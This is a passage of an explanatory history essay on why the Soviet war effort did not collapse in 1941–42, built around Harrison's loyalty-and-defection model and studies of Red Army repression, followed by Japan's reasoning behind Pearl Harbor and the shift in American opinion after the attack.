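The Soviet Union also exceeded the limit on the share of output that could go to defence, because it diverted to the war resources it needed to keep its people alive and its machines in repair. In 1942, the resources left for everything except defence were about 35% of their 1940 level. Gross investment was zero, consumption per head was some 40% below the prewar level, and people were starving. This effort could not last long, and the 1942 output figure includes some things that the country would have to do without later.

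### Capacity built in advance

Much of the *latent capacity* that the Soviet Union converted after June 1941 had been made for war rather than for civilian use. According to Harrison's encyclopedia entry *War Economy* (2003), the country had been preparing for fifteen years. In 1940 it spent about 17% of GDP on defence, and each month its industry produced 230 tanks, 700 military aircraft and 4,000 guns and mortars.

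The Bolsheviks were trying to avoid a repeat of the food shortages of the First World War. When Russian industry switched to arms in that war, it stopped making the cloth and metal goods that peasants bought with their surplus grain. Peasants then kept the grain, and the towns and the army went hungry. Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, argues that Stalin's collective farms solved this problem by force. In wartime the state took its share of the harvest first, and the peasants lived on what was left. Between 1940 and 1942 the state's share of the grain harvest rose from 38% to 47%, and its share of meat from 43% to 68%, as harvests collapsed. There was no urban famine outside besieged Leningrad.

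The other useful inheritance was mass production. In the mid-1930s the government forced arms factories to replace craft methods with standard, interchangeable parts. Between 1940 and 1942 the arms industry's real output nearly quadrupled while its workforce grew only by half, from 1.8 to 2.7 million, so each worker was producing more than twice as much. Workers and managers who had never run long production lines could hardly have achieved that during an evacuation.

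Much of the preparation was wasted. The Soviet Union built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940. These weapons did not deter Hitler, and the army lost most of its stock at once or found that it did not work. At 800 tanks a month, replacing the 30,000 tanks would have taken more than three years.

Collectivization was also of doubtful value, even if judged only by its effect on the war. Harrison thinks it brought a net gain in wartime because it let the state feed soldiers and workers, although the country would have had more food without it. But collectivization had killed millions of people and embittered the countryside, where most soldiers came from. The Great Terror of 1937–38 was supposed to remove potential traitors, but Harrison suspects it may have created more of them than it killed. The procurement figures don't measure this damage, which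 showed in how soldiers and villagers behaved in 1941.

### Surrender, welcome and panic

In the regions that the Soviet Union had annexed in 1939 and 1940, including the Baltic states and western Ukraine, many people greeted the Germans as liberators. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014), a study of loyalty in the Soviet war effort, describes locals meeting the invaders with bread and salt. Red Army men from these regions left their posts and went home. Soldiers from the older Soviet territories also deserted in Ukraine, some saying that the Bolsheviks had "sucked our blood for twenty-five years." Farther east, in the summer of 1941, villagers talked about sharing out the state's grain and the collective farms' livestock, and some secretly agreed on how to divide the fields when the Germans arrived.

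The number of Soviet prisoners is the most striking sign of failure, but also the hardest to interpret. An essay published by the Library of Social Science (2016) quotes the judgement that no European army in modern times had lost so many of its men with "so little resistance." It also warns against assuming that millions of very different soldiers shared a single motive. German armour encircled whole armies, often because Stalin had forbidden them to retreat. A man trapped near Kiev without ammunition, food or orders may have surrendered whatever he thought of communism. The total therefore includes both soldiers who were unwilling to fight and soldiers who no longer could, and nobody has a reliable way to tell how many belonged to each group.

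Two of Stalin's orders suggest that the leadership seriously doubted that its soldiers would hold. Order 270, of 16 August 1941, treated soldiers who let themselves be captured as traitors and penalized their families. Order 227, of 28 July 1942, known as "Not a step back," came after many troops fled near Rostov. It placed armed units behind the lines to shoot stragglers and men who retreated without orders. The regime also executed people for spreading defeatist rumours, some of which were accurate reports from the front.

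The authorities lost control of Moscow for a few days in mid-October 1941, as the Germans approached. Stalin ordered government offices and foreign embassies to leave the city. Factories laid off their workers, and ash from burning files drifted through the streets. A false rumour spread that Stalin had gone, and crowds rioted and looted. Aleksei Kosygin, a deputy prime minister, walked into the central government building and found the doors open and the telephones ringing. When he answered, most callers said nothing, because they were only checking whether anybody was there. One well-known man gave his name and asked whether the government was going to surrender Moscow. The authorities declared a state of siege and had looters shot. Stalin stayed, and on 7 November he reviewed a parade in Red Square.

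Harrison points out that hunger did not cause the panic in Moscow, where people still had food but believed that their leaders had deserted them. In Leningrad that winter, hundreds of thousands of people starved, and individuals stole and in some cases resorted to cannibalism, but there was no mass panic and no surrender. The contrast fits an explanation based on the third of the six questions, whether leaders can still command and be heard, better than one based on suffering alone.

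Stalin may have come close to giving up as well. Harrison reports that Stalin tried to buy peace from Hitler by offering the Baltic region, Belorussia, Moldavia and part of Ukraine. Accounts disagree about the date. One, which relies on Marshal Zhukov as a witness, puts the approach on 7 October, when the frontier armies were gone and the road to Moscow was open. Stalin's biographer Dmitri Volkogonov placed it in July, which Harrison thinks is a mistake. But July has some support from Pavel Sudoplatov, a secret police officer who later said that his superiors had ordered him to sound out the Bulgarian ambassador that summer, as disinformation meant to gain time. The two accounts may concern separate approaches. If the offer was sincere, the Soviet leadership came about as close to a settlement as the French leadership had, and it stayed in the war because Hitler thought he was about to get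 everything anyway.

### Patriotism, fear and German atrocity

Most explanations of why Soviet soldiers and workers kept going combine these three motives. Timing helps to separate them. Arms output rose in the third quarter of 1941, and the volunteers came forward at once, before most people in the interior could have known how the Germans were treating prisoners and civilians. German atrocities cannot explain that early effort. Harrison thinks it took many months, perhaps one or two years, for German conduct to fully rouse national feeling. Until then, many people were waiting to see who would win, and Soviet leaders' orders and prewar preparations kept the war effort going.

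Later the German occupation became a much more important reason to fight. Around two million Soviet prisoners had died by early 1942, so soldiers who thought of surrendering had a fair idea of what to expect. The partisans behind German lines are good evidence of this motive, because Soviet police had little reach there and the Germans killed people who helped them. Slepyan, in *Why They Fought*, finds that hundreds of thousands of people joined although they had been alienated from Stalin's regime before the war. He attributes this to political commitment, patriotism (local, national and Soviet), hatred of the enemy and a desire to avenge atrocities. Fear of Stalin influenced partisans less than it did soldiers in the army, although partisans could be harsh with reluctant villagers.

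Scholars have measured the contribution of fear best. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) used 106 million Red Army personnel records to reconstruct the wartime careers of almost 12 million soldiers. They linked these to more than 2 million prewar secret police case files to compare soldiers from places with high and low levels of repression.

Their model allows repression to work in two directions. Let $\omega$ be how hard a soldier would fight of his own accord, $r$ the repression he has seen, and $\bar a$ the effort his officers order. Repression alienates him, which lowers his own preferred effort to $\omega-\alpha r$. It also convinces him that the state will punish shirkers, and the expected penalty for falling short of the order grows with $\delta r$. He picks the effort $a$ that minimizes

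$$\left(a-(\omega-\alpha r)\right)^2+\delta r\,(a-\bar a)^2,$$

where the second term applies only if $a$ is below $\bar a$. For a soldier who falls short, the answer is

$$a^*=\frac{\omega-\alpha r+\delta r\,\bar a}{1+\delta r}.$$

Suppose the order is 10 and $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $r$ all equal 1. A reluctant soldier with $\omega=2$ raises his effort from 2 to 5.5 because he is afraid. A keen soldier with $\omega=12$, who would have exceeded his orders, drops to 11 because he has come to dislike the state and faces no penalty. Repression should therefore reduce both desertion and heroism.

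The records fit this. Soldiers from heavily repressed places were more likely to die or be wounded and less likely to desert, surrender or go missing, but they received fewer medals for bravery. The pattern also held between soldiers who grew up near each other on opposite sides of an administrative border, where repression differed mostly because local officials differed. Discrimination might explain these differences, if officers sent men from suspect districts to more dangerous places and refused them medals. Rozenas and colleagues cannot rule that out completely, but they find the same differences among men serving in the same units at the same time, and they see no sign that the army put such men in units under heavier fire.

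*Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025) examines the role of fear in the Red Army during the war, using monthly counts of the secret police officers attached to 1,048 divisions from June 1941 to May 1945. These officers could detain and punish deserters without a military tribunal, and from September 1941 they commanded the blocking companies that Stalin ordered into every rifle regiment. When the number of these officers in a division doubled, the share of its monthly losses recorded as missing fell by 1.4 percentage points, and the share recorded as killed rose by about half a point. The share of soldiers receiving medals for valour fell by a third of a point.

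Lyall and Zhukov conclude that for every two men whom the secret police kept from fleeing, three more died. That ratio looks unreliable because they get the two by applying the 1.4-point drop to the average number of missing men, although the points are a share of all losses. Measured against the same total, the drop in missing men is more than twice the rise in deaths. Either way, the effects are modest. They are also estimated over the whole war, including the years of victory when the secret police were most numerous. They reflect how soldiers responded to more or less supervision in an army where everybody already knew about the penalties, so they don't show how that army would have fought in 1941 without those penalties.

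Across 75 conflicts since 1939, Lyall and Zhukov also find that countries which used force against their own soldiers were less likely to win. This is weak evidence that coercion causes defeat, because armies that are already losing have the most reason to coerce their soldiers. But Harrison notes that military-style organization in Soviet wartime construction gave poor results when managers neglected morale, which suggests that fear alone did not get good work out of people.

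The occupation provided a small test of what a better German offer might have done. Hitler meant to give Russian peasants nothing and generally kept the collective farms, which were a convenient way of taking grain. But in the north Caucasus in 1942, the occupiers allowed some farms to break up, and Harrison finds that this encouraged people there to collaborate. The comparison is imperfect because the region had its own grievances against Moscow. Still, many of the villagers who had been dividing up the fields in 1941 wanted roughly what the Germans briefly allowed there and refused nearly everywhere else.

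## Why the Soviet war effort did not collapse: a model of loyalty and defection

Patriotism, fear and hatred of the occupier can each explain why a particular soldier or factory worker kept going in 1942. Explaining why tens of millions kept going at once is harder, because each had good reason to stop if enough others did. Harrison's *The USSR and Total War* uses a small economic model in which people choose between serving their country and looking after themselves by comparing what they can expect from each.

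### An economy that should have failed

Harrison thinks production decided the Second World War. The Allied great powers always had at least about twice the output of the Axis powers, and they eventually turned this advantage into more weapons and soldiers. The eastern front does not fit this account. In 1942 Soviet GDP was only about two-thirds of Germany's, yet the Soviet Union had more people under arms and built about four times as many tanks. Germany had other enemies, but Harrison assumes that some 90% of its armed forces faced the Soviet Union that year.

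The Soviet state managed this by stripping the civilian economy. In a 2001 draft of the paper, Harrison calculates that the number of people supplying civilians fell from 72.5 million in 1940 to 26.5 million in 1942, while the number of soldiers and war workers rose by nearly 14 million. He conjectures that Soviet output in 1942 could have either replaced the army's losses or fed the population and maintained its machinery, but not both.

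The economies of Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany collapsed under such pressure in the First World War, and those of Italy and Japan did in the Second. Harrison asks why the Soviet Union, alone among the poorer countries that were invaded, did not collapse.

### Mice and rats

In Harrison's model, people who serve the country are "mice." They work where the state sends them, obey orders, live on their rations and leave state property alone. "Rats" ignore orders, go absent, jump queues and steal. Harrison insists that mice are not better people than rats, because in the model both choose whatever serves their interests better. He defines self-interest broadly, so a soldier who deserts to protect his village counts as a rat.

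Rats steal food and supplies in the hope of surviving until victory, and machines, livestock and land in the hope that a victorious enemy will let them keep what they took. Both hopes depend on how likely defeat is, which in the model depends only on how much each side can put into the war. That depends in turn on how many people have become rats.

The payoff to serving is a person's share in the benefit of a successful defence. It falls as the number of rats grows, because fewer people are producing, more of what they produce disappears, and defeat becomes more likely. The payoff is zero if everybody defects.

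The payoff to defecting falls and then rises as more people defect. The first thieves have plenty to steal and little chance of being caught, so a few people always defect. As others join them, there is less left to take, and the authorities confiscate more of what is stolen. The payoff rises again once defectors are in the majority, because too few loyal people remain to stop them and the enemy's arrival starts to look like a chance to become the legal owner of a stolen field.

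The two curves cross twice. At the first crossing, only a few people have defected, and the situation is stable. If a few more defect, they find they would be better off serving, and some go back. The second crossing is the *point of collapse*. Once the share of defectors passes it, each person who leaves makes leaving more attractive to the next, until everybody has defected and the war is lost. That outcome is also stable, since nobody gains by going back alone.

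### A worked example

The following numbers are this reference's own illustration, and Harrison does not use them. Let $n$ be the share of people who defect, and let $M$ be the payoff to serving when everybody serves. Serving pays

$$M(1-n)$$

and defecting pays

$$110-220n+170n^2.$$

When $M=100$ and everybody serves, the payoff is 100 for serving and 110 for defecting, so some people defect. The payoffs are equal when the share of defectors, $n$, satisfies $170n^2-120n+10=0$, which gives $n\approx0.10$ and $n\approx0.61$. At 30% defectors, between these two values, the payoff is 70 for serving and about 59 for defecting, so defectors gradually return to serving. At 70%, it is 30 for serving and about 39 for defecting, so more people defect.

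| Case | Stable share of defectors | Point of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| $M=100$ | 10% | 61% |
| $M=90$ | 21% | 55% |
| $M=80$ | none | collapse is certain |
| $M=80$, and defecting pays 10 less at every $n$ | 18% | 64% |
| $M=84$, which is 5% more than 80 | 32% | 48% |

Losing territory and factories lowers $M$, because there is less to defend and less to defend it with. Foreign aid raises $M$. Harsh penalties and an enemy who refuses to reward collaborators both lower the payoff to defecting.

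The country survives the first loss of 10, although the number of defectors doubles, but it collapses after the second. As $M$ falls, the two crossings move towards each other, and at about $M=82$ they merge at 41% defectors. If $M$ falls any further, the share of defectors rises to 100%. A government watching its desertion figures would therefore see them get steadily worse but remain tolerable, and then lose control of them after one more small loss. Restoring $M$ might not undo the damage. If 70% of people had defected by the time $M$ recovered to 100, the country would still collapse, because the point of collapse at $M=100$ is 61%.

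Harrison's draft includes a more elaborate version with explicit production and theft. There, the probability of defeat is

$$p_D=\left(\frac{X}{X+Q-T}\right)^2,$$

where $X$ is the enemy's output, $Q$ is the country's own output and $T$ is what defectors steal from it. Two equal countries without any theft each have one chance in four of outright defeat. When Harrison's equations are solved with his own settings for an evenly matched enemy, the stable share comes out at about 9% and the point of collapse at about 89%. An enemy half as large again, roughly Germany's advantage in 1942, moves them only to about 12% and 80%.

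With those settings, the Soviet Union in the model is nowhere near collapse, although Harrison believes the real one was. He chose the settings to draw a clear diagram and did not fit them to Soviet data, so this result does not refute him. But it means his case for a near miss comes from the historical record of surrenders, looting and absenteeism, and he grants that nobody can measure how close collapse was.

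### Stalin's penalties and Hitler's terms

In 1942 the Soviet government could offer little reward for loyalty, so it made disloyalty more dangerous. Stalin issued orders against surrender and retreat, and courts sent hundreds of thousands of people who had left war work without permission to prisons and camps. The regime threatened collaborators with death, so even people who expected Germany to win could not count on living to enjoy what they gained. It also tried to control what people believed about the chances of defeat. In the autumn of 1941 it closed Moscow and Leningrad to refugees from the occupied areas, who would have brought news of the defeats, and it delayed evacuating civilians from Leningrad and Stalingrad for similar reasons.

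Lyall and Zhukov provide a small test of what the penalties achieved by comparing two similar rifle divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in September and October 1941. The 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. In October, prisoners made up about 4% of the 168th's recorded losses and 20% of the 90th's, while the dead made up 34% of the 168th's and 19% of the 90th's. Soldiers of the 90th talked openly of surrender, and its commanders avoided counter-attacks because they feared men would slip away. This fits the model, but the percentages come from only about 400 personnel records for each division, and the two had almost the same share of missing men that month. The 90th also went through a string of commanders, which could account for much of the disorder.

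In the model, the enemy's terms matter even more than penalties. Harrison's equations include the probability that the enemy will honour claims to stolen property, which he sets at one half. If it is zero, the second crossing disappears, and so does the point of collapse. People still steal food, and about 6% of them defect, but nobody has a reason to bet on defeat. An invader who is certain to offer nothing can't start this kind of run of defections, though it can still wreck the country's economy.

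Hitler promised ethnic Russians little or nothing, and some German officials saw that this was hurting the war effort. In October 1942, in *Memorandum by Brautigam Concerning Conditions in Occupied Areas of the USSR*, Brautigam (1942) blamed the "enormous resistance of the Eastern peoples" on Germany's decision to fight for colonial land and the destruction of Russia as well as against Bolshevism. He thought Germany would long since have won a war against Bolshevism alone. He was not a neutral judge, since he worked for Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied east, who wanted to win over the non-Russian peoples and kept losing arguments about it. Eight months earlier, in *Rosenberg Letter to Keitel Concerning Maltreatment of USSR Prisoners of War*, Rosenberg (1942) had made a related complaint to the head of the armed forces high command. He wrote that the prisoners were valuable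 for propaganda, and that Germany had particular reason to consider their treatment because the war in the east was not over.

By then it was too late for most of them. The Saxon Memorials Foundation's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war* estimates that about 5.7 million Red Army soldiers were taken prisoner and that about two-thirds of them died. Other estimates of the death rate are somewhat lower.

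Germany's confidence helps to explain why it offered potential defectors so little. According to a secret report, *The Use by the Germans of Soviet Nationals Against the Soviet Union*, the Germans were convinced of a speedy victory and did not intend to make allies of anti-Bolshevik prisoners when they began the campaign. An attacker who expects the other side to collapse sees no need to reward defection, and so gives up one of the things that might have caused the collapse. In 1940 Germany had given France terms that a cabinet could accept. It could hardly have made a similar offer in the east without giving up the land it had invaded to get.

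This argument works better for 1942 than for 1941, because people act on the terms they expect. Peasants who hoped to divide up the collective farms expected a high reward for defecting until they found out that this would not happen. Germany's refusal to reward collaborators could steady the Soviet war effort only once people knew about it.

### What five per cent could do

Allied aid, most of which came from the United States under the Lend-Lease programme, added about 5% to Soviet output in 1942 and about 10% in each of the next two years. Even the 5% mattered, because household consumption had already fallen by more than half, from 122.8 billion rubles in 1940 to 52.6 billion in 1942, at 1937 prices. If the state had taken the value of that year's aid, 7.8 billion rubles, from households instead, their consumption would have fallen by a further 15%. Harrison thinks the state would have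 cut both military and civilian spending without the aid, so the loss to households would have been smaller than this.

Whether the aid was decisive depends on how close the country was to collapse. In the worked example, raising $M$ from 80 to 84 turns certain collapse into survival, though with a third of the population defecting. Raising it by the same percentage from 100 only reduces the stable share of defectors from 10% to 5%. Harrison concludes that collapse was near in 1942 and would have been nearer without Lend-Lease. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion. He adds that, according to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, Stalin told Khrushchev several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without Allied aid. That remark was about the whole war, including the years when the aid was much larger than in 1942.

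The United States was in a far stronger position when Japan attacked it than the Soviet Union was against Germany. Americans had great wealth to defend, and Japan had little to offer potential defectors. If the United States and Japan had committed their whole 1941 output, Harrison's formula gives a probability of American defeat of about 2%, compared with about 36% for the Soviet Union against Germany in 1942. Americans also broke rationing rules and price controls, but Harrison sees "not the slightest chance" that this could have grown into a collapse. He allows that a more faint-hearted or more isolationist administration might have chosen a less belligerent response.

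### Overy's objection

In a 1998 essay Harrison wrote that "Ultimately, economics determined the outcome" of the war. The historian Richard Overy replied in the *Times Literary Supplement* that this left no room for moral, political, technical and organizational factors, which played a part in each country to varying degrees. He had already argued this in *Why the Allies Won* (1995), concluding that the Allies "turned their economic strength into effective fighting power" and their people's moral energies into a will to win (quoted in the New York Review of Books). He also wrote that much could depend on a few people or a little luck (quoted in *To Russia, with thanks*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education). At Stalingrad, he writes, a few thousand desperately brave men held the Germans long enough for the Soviet trap to close.

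Harrison answers with a model that gives Overy's factors a limited role. He now accepts that economic determinism makes bad history. When one side is far richer, poor morale or bad organization will not make it lose the war. When resources are closely matched, a country may be near collapse, and a small change in fear, loyalty or administration can decide whether it survives. In the 2001 draft he wrote that such factors "play a significant role" only in close contests. The 2005 published version goes further and credits them with deciding the outcome on the eastern front.

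This is a fair concession, but Overy could ask for more. Harrison and Overy agree that the Soviet Union outbuilt Germany because its factories had switched to mass production while German ones still worked more like craft workshops. Three-quarters of the tanks Soviet industry built during the war were versions of a single model, the T-34. Production figures therefore already include an organizational advantage. In 1942 the Soviet Union was behind Germany in GDP but well ahead in weapons production, so the model's probability of defeat depends heavily on which measure it uses. Harrison's claim that resources were too close to settle the matter is based on GDP. A Red Army officer who could see more Soviet tanks arriving than German ones might have judged the odds quite differently.

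Overy also puts more emphasis on timing. According to War Room's *With such overwhelming numbers, how could the Allies not win*, he argues that the Allies learned and innovated just fast enough to win time for mass production. The model compares payoffs at a given moment, so it cannot represent a country that will be much stronger in six months if it can hold on until then.

### Russia in 1917

Harrison cites the collapse of the Russian war effort in the First World War as a reason to have expected another in 1942. That collapse also fits his model poorly. In 1917 most of the German army was in the west, so if the probability of defeat depended only on production, Russians should have been more willing to keep serving then than in 1942.

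The model can explain some of the difference through penalties and food. The tsarist state had no collective farms through which to seize grain, and by the summer of 1917 officers had largely lost the power to punish deserters. Peasants were also seizing landowners' fields, and many soldiers went home to get their share. In the model, people grab land because they expect the invader to confirm their ownership. In 1917 the Bolsheviks endorsed the seizures the day after they took power, so the peasants did not need the Germans to do it. A domestic movement can reward defection just as an enemy can, so by crushing every rival at home, Stalin had removed one of the ways a war effort can collapse. A small change would let the model include this, but Harrison does not make it.

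It would also help explain why Russia had a revolution during the war of 1904–1905, despite having a much larger economy than Japan. Very few Russians stood to lose property if Japan won in Manchuria, so their payoff to serving was low however rich the country was.

### Rumour, anger and leaders

Everyone in the model knows how many others have defected, but in reality people have to guess, and a wrong guess can cause defections. In the worked example with $M=100$, suppose that only 10% have defected but a rumour persuades everybody that the figure is 70%. They compare 30 for serving with 39 for defecting, so they defect, which makes the rumour true. Something like this began in Moscow in October 1941, when people believed that Stalin had left. *Until the Bitter End* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) similarly argues that soldiers fight if they expect their comrades to fight, so surrender spreads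 from one battle to the next. This supports Harrison's assumption that people's choices depend on one another, although contagion can happen without a sharp threshold.

The model also leaves out anger and identity. Suppose an atrocity makes people value resistance whatever its chances of success, and that this adds 10 to the payoff to serving. With $M=80$, the stable share returns to 18% and the point of collapse to 64%, as they do when a penalty lowers the payoff to defecting by 10, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters. Desertion figures therefore cannot show whether anger or fear kept people in line. The partisans' behaviour and the records of medals for bravery are more useful for that. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Roger Reese's *Why Stalin's Soldiers Fought* reports that he found a wide variety of motives among Red Army soldiers, and that their morale tended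 to rise as the war went on. Morale would also rise in Harrison's model once defeat became less likely, so this finding does not distinguish between the explanations either.

In the model, people either serve or defect, so it can explain how a country survives an attack but not why those who stayed worked longer hours or volunteered. *Backlash* in the sense used here requires something more, such as anger, or a government that can demand more of people who have already decided to stay.

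Finally, the model is about citizens, but wars often end because leaders stop them. Harrison extends it to a dictator's officials, who stay loyal as long as their share of what the dictator controls is worth more than what they could steal. They might defect if a rival ruler offered to share the spoils with the first to do so. In the model, the dictator himself never considers giving up. Park (2016) argues in *Deciding on Defeat* that states quit wars when their decision-makers feel highly vulnerable, which can happen well before the enemy has destroyed their forces. The French cabinet quit in this way in 1940, and Stalin may have been ready to do so in 1941.

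## Pearl Harbor: what the attack changed and what was already under way

Harrison puts the American economy in 1940 at 943 billion dollars, almost five times Japan's 192 billion. Japan's leaders knew roughly the size of the gap, because their staffs had been studying it for more than a year when the carriers sailed for Hawaii. They hoped the Americans might lose heart. Americans became more determined instead, but they had already been arming for eighteen months, so the attack does not account for all of the mobilization that followed.

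### Studies that advised against the war

In the summer of 1940 the Japanese army asked the cabinet's Planning Agency whether the country could fight for the oil of Southeast Asia. According to Aizawa's *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*, the agency reported in August that supplies of most basic necessities would fall by nearly half. It thought a short war might be feasible if the government cut civilian demand to the extreme. The army was then thinking of a war against Britain alone. The navy believed the United States would join in, and the navy minister ordered his department to contribute nothing to the research. In June 1941 Imperial General Headquarters concluded that Japan lacked the strength to plan a simultaneous war against Britain and the United States.

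That summer a group of young officials and officers at the government's Total War Research Institute played out the war as a mock cabinet. They predicted early victories, then exhaustion, then defeat when the Soviet Union joined Japan's enemies. Participants later recalled that the army minister, Tōjō Hideki, told them nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 either.

The loss of American oil made it harder for Japan to wait. In late July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, a step their planners had classed as short of war. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets and cutting off oil. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar study in the Japanese Monographs series, reports that this response completely surprised both headquarters and the government. Admiral Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, told the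 Emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war.

The Japanese government and high command spent the last week of October going through the questions again. Their answers survive in *Conclusions Reached After Study*. For diplomatic reasons they thought it better to wait until about March 1942, when they expected Britain to be more stretched and the Soviet Union weaker. But they judged that waiting that long would make an offensive impossible, because Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by more than 10% in two months, and about 4,000 soldiers a month were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya. The leaders settled on early December. They also accepted that Japan could not force the United States to submit and would have to prepare for a long war.

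Japan's own studies had found that it could not sustain this kind of war. Helfstein used prospect theory to explain why victims fight on at bad odds, and the theory fits an attacker running out of oil just as well. Japan could have stopped the loss of oil by withdrawing from China, but its leaders counted withdrawal as a loss too. Hara Yoshimichi, president of the Privy Council, told the final conference on 1 December that further concessions would wipe out Japan's gains from its war with China in 1894. He also said that victory in the first phase was beyond doubt but that a long war would be extremely difficult.

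The timetable had another drawback. The October papers assumed that Germany would beat the Soviet Union, though perhaps slowly. The Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before the raid on Hawaii. If the Japanese government had waited until March, it would have known about the counter-attack.

### Two ideas about American morale

On 7 January 1941 Admiral Yamamoto, the fleet commander, sent the navy minister a memorandum titled "Views on military preparations." According to Defense Media Network, he asked the minister to burn it without showing it to anyone.

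The Japanese navy had long planned to wait for the American fleet to cross the Pacific and then destroy it in one great battle, as it had destroyed the Russians at Tsushima. Yamamoto pointed out that the navy had never won this battle in its own exercises. According to the Hoover Institution's account of the planning, the umpires usually stopped the game before Japan's strength ran out. The Americans could also choose when to come, and their shipyards were pulling ahead. He therefore proposed to wreck their fleet in the first hours of the war. He wrote, in Aizawa's translation, that this could destroy the morale of the US Navy and the American people beyond recovery, and that Japan must be ready to "win or lose the war on the first day."

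Stille, in *Yamamoto and the Planning for Pearl Harbor*, argues that Yamamoto wanted to sink battleships more than carriers because the American public saw battleships as the symbol of naval power. When it seemed that torpedoes would not work in the shallow harbour, he considered dropping the operation, even though dive-bombers could still have sunk carriers.

When Yamamoto's staff officer presented the plan in April, the Naval General Staff rejected the claim that the attack would break American morale. Yamamoto then began to stress that crippling the Pacific Fleet would protect the flank of the southern invasions. *Operational Plans of the Japanese Navy against the United States* records that in the September war games, the officers playing the attack expected to sink about two-thirds of the American capital ships in harbour and to lose two or three aircraft carriers. They put the chance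 of finding the main American fleet at anchor at about even. In October all but one of the admirals at a conference on Yamamoto's flagship opposed the attack. He got his way by threatening to resign along with his entire staff. The operation went ahead although most of the navy's leaders never accepted his argument about morale.

The Japanese government had another theory. In mid-November it adopted a plan for ending the war, its only war plan at the national level. Japan would seize the resources of the south and dig in. Germany and Italy would help defeat Britain, and the Americans would then lose the will to continue alone. Propaganda would persuade them that a war against Japan was meaningless. Japan would leave the existing Philippine government in place to show that it had no political interest there. A later peace offer might include tin and rubber.

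Japan had some reason to expect that Americans would tire of a distant war, since many of them in 1941 did not want to fight for British Malaya. But the plan depended on Americans caring little about the war, and Yamamoto's operation began it by killing more than two thousand of them. Aizawa notes that Yamamoto's approach was also inconsistent with the plan in another way, because the plan called for a defensive war once Japan had taken the south, while Yamamoto wanted to keep attacking. The attack's effect on American morale seems to have been just as damaging to the plan.

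At a conference on 5 November, Hara warned that Americans might transfer their hatred from Hitler to Japan, partly because of race.

Japan then made things worse by accidentally delivering its final note after the bombing had started. But Americans would have had reason to complain of treachery even if the note had arrived on time, because it only broke off negotiations. The Foreign Ministry had refused the navy's request to add a statement that Japan would now act freely.

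### Damage

The raid killed more than 2,400 people and wounded nearly 1,200. National Geographic's *Japan had little chance of victory* (2022) counts all eight battleships and eleven other warships as sunk or severely damaged. The *Arizona* and the *Oklahoma* never returned to service, but the other six battleships did. The fuel tanks and repair yards were nearly untouched, and the Pacific Fleet's three carriers were elsewhere. The Japanese lost 29 aircraft and no carriers, far less than their war games had predicted.

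The losses were tiny relative to American production. The raid destroyed about 190 aircraft on Oahu, which American factories could replace in less than four days at their 1941 rate of around 19,000 military aircraft a year. Battleships took years to replace, but those in the harbour were old and too slow to sail with carriers. In the first section's terms, the fraction of output destroyed was practically zero. Japan had gambled almost entirely on the other term, the share of output that Americans would choose to devote to the war.

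Yamamoto seems to have understood this. He remarked afterwards that there was no glory in having mauled a "sleeping enemy" who was now awake. The better-known line, in which he fears he has woken a sleeping giant and filled him with a terrible resolve, has no known source in his writings. The 1970 film *Tora! Tora! Tora!* made it famous.

Americans at the time heard a different quotation. In December 1941 Time printed a letter, released by Japan's official news agency, in which Yamamoto appeared to look forward to dictating peace in the White House. He had meant that Japan would have to march all the way to Washington to win, but the agency had cut the ending, in which he asked whether the politicians who talked so lightly of war were ready for that. American readers took his sarcasm about the difficulty of the war as evidence of how much Japan wanted.

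### American opinion before and after

On 12 August 1941 the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 for a bill to keep drafted men in the army beyond the twelve months they had been promised. This vote is the usual evidence for a divided America. The draft itself would have continued either way, since the law of 1940 still had years to run. Some who voted no thought the government was breaking its word. Defeating the bill would still have damaged the army badly, because many of its trained men would have gone home that autumn.

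A later vote is better evidence of division over the war itself. In November the House agreed by 212 to 194 to let armed American merchant ships sail into the war zones. By then German submarines had torpedoed two American destroyers in the Atlantic, killing about a hundred sailors on one of them, the *Reuben James*. The attacks produced no great rally. The destroyers had been escorting British convoys, so opponents of Roosevelt's policy could blame it as well as the Germans.

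Polls show a less isolationist public. Gallup regularly asked whether it was more important to stay out of the war or to help Britain win, even at the risk of getting into it. In the spring of 1940 almost two-thirds preferred to stay out, but by late 1941 around two-thirds preferred to help. A similar majority wanted to stop Japan from becoming more powerful, even if that risked war. Large majorities still opposed entering the war immediately.

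The Senate voted for war on Japan by 82 to 0, and the House by 388 to 1. Jeannette Rankin of Montana, a pacifist who had also voted against war in 1917, cast the only vote against. In Gallup's poll of mid-December 1941, 97% of respondents approved of the declaration. Within four days of the attack, the America First Committee, the largest organization opposed to intervention, with perhaps 800,000 members, decided to dissolve, though its leaders insisted that their principles had been right.

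Roosevelt's approval rose from 72% in November to 84% in January. This rally was modest, mainly because he was already popular. The attack changed opinion about going to war far more than it changed opinion about the president.

Interviewers for these polls filled quotas, and tended to interview too many men and too few poor and Black Americans. The political scientist Adam Berinsky reweighted many of the polls for *In Time of War* (2009), which argues that Americans took their views on the war largely from political leaders they trusted. If so, Pearl Harbor mattered partly because it ended the argument among leaders. Prominent isolationists called for victory within hours, and their followers no longer had leaders telling them that the war was a mistake. This effect is hard to separate from the public's own reaction to the attack, because the leaders and the public were responding to the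 same news.

Men queued outside recruiting offices on 8 December, and some offices stayed open all night. That shows resolve, at least for the first weeks. But about 10 million of the roughly 16 million Americans who served in the war were draftees, and some of the volunteers enlisted so they could choose their service before they were drafted. In December 1942 Roosevelt ended voluntary enlistment for most men of draft age because it was taking skilled workers out of the factories.

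Strikes are a better test of how long the unity lasted. American industry lost about 23 million working days to strikes in 1941. After the attack, union leaders promised not to strike, and the total fell to about 4 million in 1942. In 1943 it climbed back above 13 million, largely because of the coal miners. But the strikers wanted better pay, and hardly any of them wanted the country to stop fighting.

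### A mobilization already eighteen months old

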